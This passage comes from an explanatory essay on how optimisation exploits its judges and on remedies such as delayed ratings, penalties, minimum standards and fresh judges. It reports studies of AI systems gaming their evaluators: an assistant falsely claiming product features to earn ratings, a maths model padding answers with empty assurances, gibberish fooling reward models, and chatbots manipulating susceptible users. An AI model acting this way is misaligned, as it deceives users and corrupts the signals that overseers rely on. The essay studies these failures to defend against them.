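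In a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose a topic but not an idea, spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
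|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Overall, the AI ideas went from 0.79 points ahead to 0.56 points behind. With only 43 projects, the final difference was not statistically significant on any measure, so it could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

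Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and poorly chosen measures that few reviewers of the proposals had mentioned.

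Some AI proposals also called for more work than anyone could do in three months. One planned to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer said this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out had a language model rate the answers instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and no human ideas did. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

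Poor execution is not an obvious explanation either. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113), but reviewers rated the code as equally good and found that both sets of projects stayed about equally close to the original ideas.

This result meets the test for exploitation much better than anything about stories or poems. The match is imperfect because mostly different people reviewed the proposals and the finished projects, but the reviewers had similar backgrounds and used nearly the same form. The evidence covers only cheap experiments with prompts, and only ideas from a 2024 model. Among the 24 AI ideas, those that reviewers had found most exciting as proposals tended to excite the later reviewers less.

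## What keeps a search from exploiting its judges?

One remedy for exploitation is to collect ratings later. Reviewers of research ideas changed their minds after somebody carried the ideas out, and shoppers changed theirs after they learned what they had bought. Other remedies weaken the search, add requirements or change the judge. Most of them work only if somebody can check value separately from the score.

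### Rating after the consequences

A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the shopper expects to be pleased and gives a high rating. *RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, replaces the guess with a simulated outcome. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the television has the feature the customer wanted, and the customer rates the advice after learning that result.

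The simulator can make mistakes, as long as the assistant can't influence them. Suppose a customer gives 5 points to a purchase that seems suitable, 1 point to one that turns out to lack the feature, and 3 points to an honest answer that none of the televisions has it. With immediate ratings, falsely claiming that a television has the feature earns 5 and honesty earns 3. If the simulator reveals the missing feature 80% of the time, the false claim earns only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 on average. Honesty earns more as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

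The table gives the results of the test with 200 people. A purchase that lacked the required feature counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the advice (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
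| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People advised by the first assistant would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their decisions, but the ratings from people advised by the second assistant did.

A language model supplied all the training ratings, so the assistants could have learned to please only that model. The test is convincing because it used real people, whom the assistants had not been trained to please. But it depended on a list of each product's real features, and nobody has such a list for a career or a novel. The researchers also note that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in many stages.

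Waiting doesn't help if people never discover that they were wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real language model use, identified users who had adopted false beliefs that the AI endorsed and then acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users still held the belief. Other users regretted sending personal messages that the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study could detect regret only if users mentioned it in the same conversation, so it may have missed people who changed their minds afterwards. Still, a survey sent a week later to the users with false beliefs might well have recorded approval.

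### Searching less hard

A developer can also limit how far the search goes. In preference training, the usual method penalizes the model more the further its outputs diverge from those of a *reference model*, typically a copy from before this stage.

The earlier formula for sycophancy applies here too. If one output scores *d* points more than all the others, training at strength *β* multiplies its odds by e<sup>*βd*</sup>. A heavier penalty makes *β* smaller. The table shows the effect on three outputs, each considered separately.

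| Output | Share before training | Lead in score | Share after, *β* = 1 | Share after, *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and slightly better | 10% | 1 | 23% | 45% |
| Rare and much better | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 1 in 6,700 | 2% |
| Rare with an enormous score | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

The rare output in the second row might be a brilliant story or a trick that fools the judge. The penalty suppresses both because it depends only on how unusual an output is. A model under a heavy penalty therefore mostly produces more of the better things it already made, and little that is new. The third row shows that the penalty can also fail. If the judge occasionally makes enormous errors, even a very rare trick can come to dominate the model's output.

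Early stopping has a similar drawback. A search that ends after 20 rounds can't reach anything that takes 200, such as the Picbreeder car that began as an alien face. It is hard to measure how much good work such limits exclude, because nobody sees it.

Developers also have to know when to stop training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model to solve school maths problems without telling it the answers. The same model served as the evaluator. It was given each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the more likely it was to answer "Yes", the higher the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in training with known answers. But when the researchers kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward went on rising.

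Stopping at the peak would have kept the gain, but the researchers couldn't identify the peak from the reward. They could find it only because they had the correct answers. Stopping also doesn't repair the evaluator, so a longer run could still find the same weakness. Setting the strength of a penalty is difficult for the same reason, because a developer needs some measure of real quality to tell whether the penalty is too light or too heavy.

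### Minimum standards

Instead of limiting the whole search, a developer can forbid it to buy popularity with poor quality. Kuaishou's system for personalised video advertisements, described earlier, does this with a reward of the following form:

reward = viewers' reactions − *λ*<sub>a</sub> × shortfall in alignment − *λ*<sub>q</sub> × shortfall in quality

A shortfall is how far a video falls below a minimum standard, and it is zero for any video that meets it. The weights *λ*<sub>a</sub> and *λ*<sub>q</sub> change during training and rise when videos keep missing a standard.

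Suppose the minimum for quality is 71 points and every video meets the standard for alignment.

| Video | Reactions | Quality | Reward if *λ*<sub>q</sub> = 0.5 | Reward if *λ*<sub>q</sub> = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 9 | 65 | 6 | 3 |
| Solid | 4 | 75 | 4 | 4 |
| Superb | 4 | 95 | 4 | 4 |

The sensational video's popularity makes up for its poor quality at the lower weight, but not at the higher one. The superb video scores no higher than the solid one, so the system isn't rewarded for exceeding the minimum quality. This is worse for viewers, but it also means the system gains nothing by fooling the judge of quality any further once a video has passed.

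The protection depends on what the standards measure and who applies them. Cheng and colleagues used trained reward models to score each video's quality and its "alignment", meaning how well it matched the user's predicted interests. For the part of the system that makes the videos, they set the minimum for each score 1.1 standard deviations above an earlier version's average. If those scores followed a bell curve, about 14% of the earlier version's videos would have passed each minimum. Viewers had no say in either standard. Because alignment did not measure whether a video's claims about a product were true, a misleading video that looked good and matched the user's interests could pass both.

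Cheng and colleagues used different judges for the final evaluation. Three commercial AI models preferred the new system's videos in 70.1% of comparisons and those made by a fixed production process in 28.7%. Twenty people, including engineers, product managers and advertisers, preferred the new system's videos by a smaller margin, 52.9% to 34.4%. The two systems differed in much more than their minimum standards, so the comparison can't show how much the standards helped. The AI judges were also instructed to award points for suspenseful openings and urgent calls to action, tricks that a minimum standard might be expected to restrain.

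### New judges for the winners

The gap between the AI judges and the people suggests testing a search by showing its winners to people who had no part in choosing them. Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, did this with pictures from a neural network trained on about 81,000 artworks. They bred 15 pictures at a time for 25 generations. In one version, five people rated every picture from 1 to 10, and higher average ratings made pictures more likely to have offspring. In another, an aesthetic model trained on photographs scored by hobby photographers rated the pictures.

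Scores rose in both versions. Afterwards, 31 new people compared ten of the best pictures from each version with random pictures from the same network. They preferred the pictures bred by the five raters 60% of the time, but those bred by the aesthetic model only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. The model's scores had risen without the pictures becoming more appealing to these viewers, and many of the pictures it scored highest were blurred. The raters' choices produced a modest gain, at least at first sight. Only one group of five bred pictures, so another group might have done better or worse.

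New judges have to see the candidates that the search selects. In the planning experiment with simulated robots, the scorer that did best on held-out pairs was the worst guide to the planner's own proposals.

A search also needs new judges to check its results. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a system, none of them better than random, and shows each version's pictures to a fresh panel for 310 comparisons, the number in Hall and Yaman's test. If the answers are independent, chance typically shifts each result by about 2.8 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will typically appear to win about 55% of the time. Choosing that version makes the panels part of the search, so another panel has to check it.

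Adding more judges to the training itself is therefore a different and weaker remedy. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four evaluators, the reward rose more smoothly but accuracy still collapsed. The generator found arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

### Rewarding difference

Rewarding novelty as well as appeal makes it harder for a search to repeat one successful trick. The program keeps an archive of earlier results and measures how much each new candidate differs from the most similar ones. A tenth picture with the same pair of eyes would score low on novelty, even if people still liked it.

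The weakness is the measure of distance. Suppose a program compares black-and-white pictures by counting the points at which they differ. Two pictures of random static differ at about half their points, while two quite different portraits on white backgrounds might differ at only a fifth. A generator could therefore keep scoring highly forever by producing static, even though nobody would find the hundredth screen of it new.

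A search can also exploit a novelty measure more subtly, by producing trivial variations. Zhang and colleagues, who developed OMNI, describe a robot that could endlessly rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations. Rewarding *learning progress*, the recent change in how often a program succeeds at a task, doesn't solve this, because each new arrangement may be a task the robot can still learn.

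Hall and Yaman required a minimum difference between pictures instead of rewarding difference. Each picture was generated from a list of 100 numbers. If the differences between two pictures' numbers added up to less than 25, the program replaced one picture with a random newcomer. Two random pictures differ by about 113 on average, so the rule removed only pictures whose numbers were unusually close. It brought in 17 newcomers during the human-guided run, and the raters scored 14 of them above the average for their generation. The raters may have liked the change, though the program had also refined each newcomer with the aesthetic model. The rule doesn't measure how good a picture is or whether a difference in the numbers matters to a viewer.

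### A language model as the judge of interest

OMNI uses a language model to identify trivial variations. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that such a model has been trained on a vast amount of writing about what interests or bores people. They tested the idea in Crafter, a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, where a program learns to collect materials and make tools.

The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the program could never complete. OMNI first favoured tasks on which the program was making progress. It then gave the language model, GPT-3, some examples of interesting choices and a list of tasks the program already did well. OMNI greatly reduced how often the program practised the tasks that GPT-3 labelled as boring. In the table, a task counts as learned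 if the program succeeds at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 78% |

With OMNI, the program learned more tasks, even though it rarely practised the boring ones. Collecting one piece of wood is presumably good practice for collecting three. The game itself recorded each success, so the language model could not inflate the result. OMNI also did better than choosing tasks by learning progress alone in two other simulations, one of rooms and objects and one of a kitchen, where GPT-4 invented the tasks.

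The experiment is weaker evidence that a language model can judge what is interesting. The researchers decided which Crafter tasks were boring, and the model did almost as well as a perfect judge that applied their definition. This shows that the model could sensibly distinguish new tasks from repeats, but not that it could recognise an interesting theorem or painting unlike anything it has read about.

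*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the system so that a language model writes the code for each new task, including the simulated world and the reward. The model receives a few similar tasks from the archive, both solved and unsolved, and proposes another. A second check compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. In one run, a simulated robot learned 16 such tasks and failed at six, and the check rejected one proposal. When the robot failed to cross terrain with obstacles, the system proposed an easier course with fewer obstacles.

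Faldor and colleagues found that the tasks were more varied with the interest checks than without them. The full system also produced more new tasks that were learnable, solved and interesting. But a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting, so this result partly repeats the judgement that selected the tasks. In a separate check, fifty people judged whether the robot had completed its tasks. They agreed with the program's verdict only 72.7% of the time, even though whether a robot did what the task described is a fairly concrete question.

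### When the generator learns to fool the model

Both versions of OMNI use the language model mainly as a filter, and nobody trained the task generator to get past it. Models that work well as filters can fail badly once a generator is trained to get past them.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to find text that a reward model would score highly, without requiring the text to make sense. The main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Good answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average. Two versions of the search produced meaningless strings that averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the first version, 97.6% of the strings outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and in the second, all 800 did.

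Random text averaged −3.4, so the search had to find the particular kinds of gibberish that the reward model overrated. Ordinary preference training would be less likely to produce such gibberish, because it usually penalizes straying from a reference model, and the researchers deliberately removed that penalty. Any human reader would reject the strings at once. The result shows that a search can heavily exploit a reward model standing in for human judges, even one that ranks high on a public test.

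Rentschler and Roberts trained a maths model that exploited its evaluator in a more readable way. As the model's accuracy collapsed, its solutions filled up with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. The evaluator seems to have been biased towards agreeing.

The researchers prevented the collapse by showing the evaluator the correct answer to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable with known answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with 1%. So few can be enough because a wrong solution can lose far more reward when the evaluator has the answer than empty assurances gain when it doesn't. The reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of answering "Yes". If empty assurances raise that probability from 0.90 to 0.99, the gain is about 0.095. If an evaluator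 that has the answer gives a right solution a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one only 0.0001, the wrong one earns about 9.2 less, a difference nearly 100 times the gain.

| Problems with known answers | Average gain from the trick | Average loss from the trick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.094 | 0.092 |
| 10% | 0.086 | 0.92 |

At 1%, the trick gains the generator little, and at 10% it loses far more than it gains. The method works only if the generator can't tell which problems come with an answer. If it could, it might solve those properly and use the trick on the rest, much as chatbots in an earlier experiment manipulated only susceptible users. The method also needs questions with right answers, so it wouldn't help a developer who wants better poems and has no answer key to show the evaluator. The experiment covered only school maths and a small model.

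### An artist and an AI critic

In art, the closest thing to an answer key is the artist's own opinion. In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack compared a professional artist's taste with that of a model that takes images and text as input. The artist had written a program that makes abstract line drawings from 17 adjustable numbers, and had exhibited and sold work made with it. The artist made 1,500 comparisons among 100 drawings. The researchers told the model to judge pairs as an experienced art critic would, and turned both sets of choices into rankings.

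The model's and the artist's rankings of the 100 drawings had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.06 to 0.43 for older complexity formulas. But the model's top five included none of the artist's top five, and their top tens shared only one drawing. The model was evidently good at placing the many messy, random drawings below the better ones. However, it was poor at picking the very best, which matters most in a search that breeds from the winners.

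The artist then used the model to breed new drawings. Over several generations, the drawings often became too dark and dense, even with instructions to avoid this. A general request for artistic quality worked better than a request for a bird or a tree. Even so, the artist found several drawings that might be useful, and felt more in control than with a simpler model that scored one picture at a time.

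The experiment involved one artist and one drawing program, so other combinations might work better or worse. It suggests having the model discard the failures and the artist choose among the rest. The artist's choice then provides a check that the model's scores can't, though the artist will never see any good drawings the model discarded.

### What to do without an independent check

The remedies differ in how much they need to know about real value.

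| Remedy | What it needs from outside the search |
|---|---|
| Rating after the consequences | The real outcome, or a simulator that knows the relevant facts |
| Penalties and early stopping | Nothing to apply them, but a measure of real quality to set them well |
| Minimum standards | A judge of the standard that the generator can't easily fool |
| New judges | People or tests that played no part in the search |
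| Rewarding difference | Nothing, but it can't tell good from bad |
| A model of human interest | Known answers or human opinions to catch its mistakes |

Such information is easy to get in maths, shopping and game-playing. A story or a picture has no correct answer, but the people who chose it can say later whether they still like it, so a developer who can wait can use their later opinions as a check. The hardest cases are those where the search has changed people's tastes or given them a belief that they never discover is false.

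In those cases a developer can still limit the damage by asking people beforehand what they want, running fewer rounds, keeping several lines of candidates going under different judges (as Picbreeder did), and saving earlier versions in case people come to prefer them.
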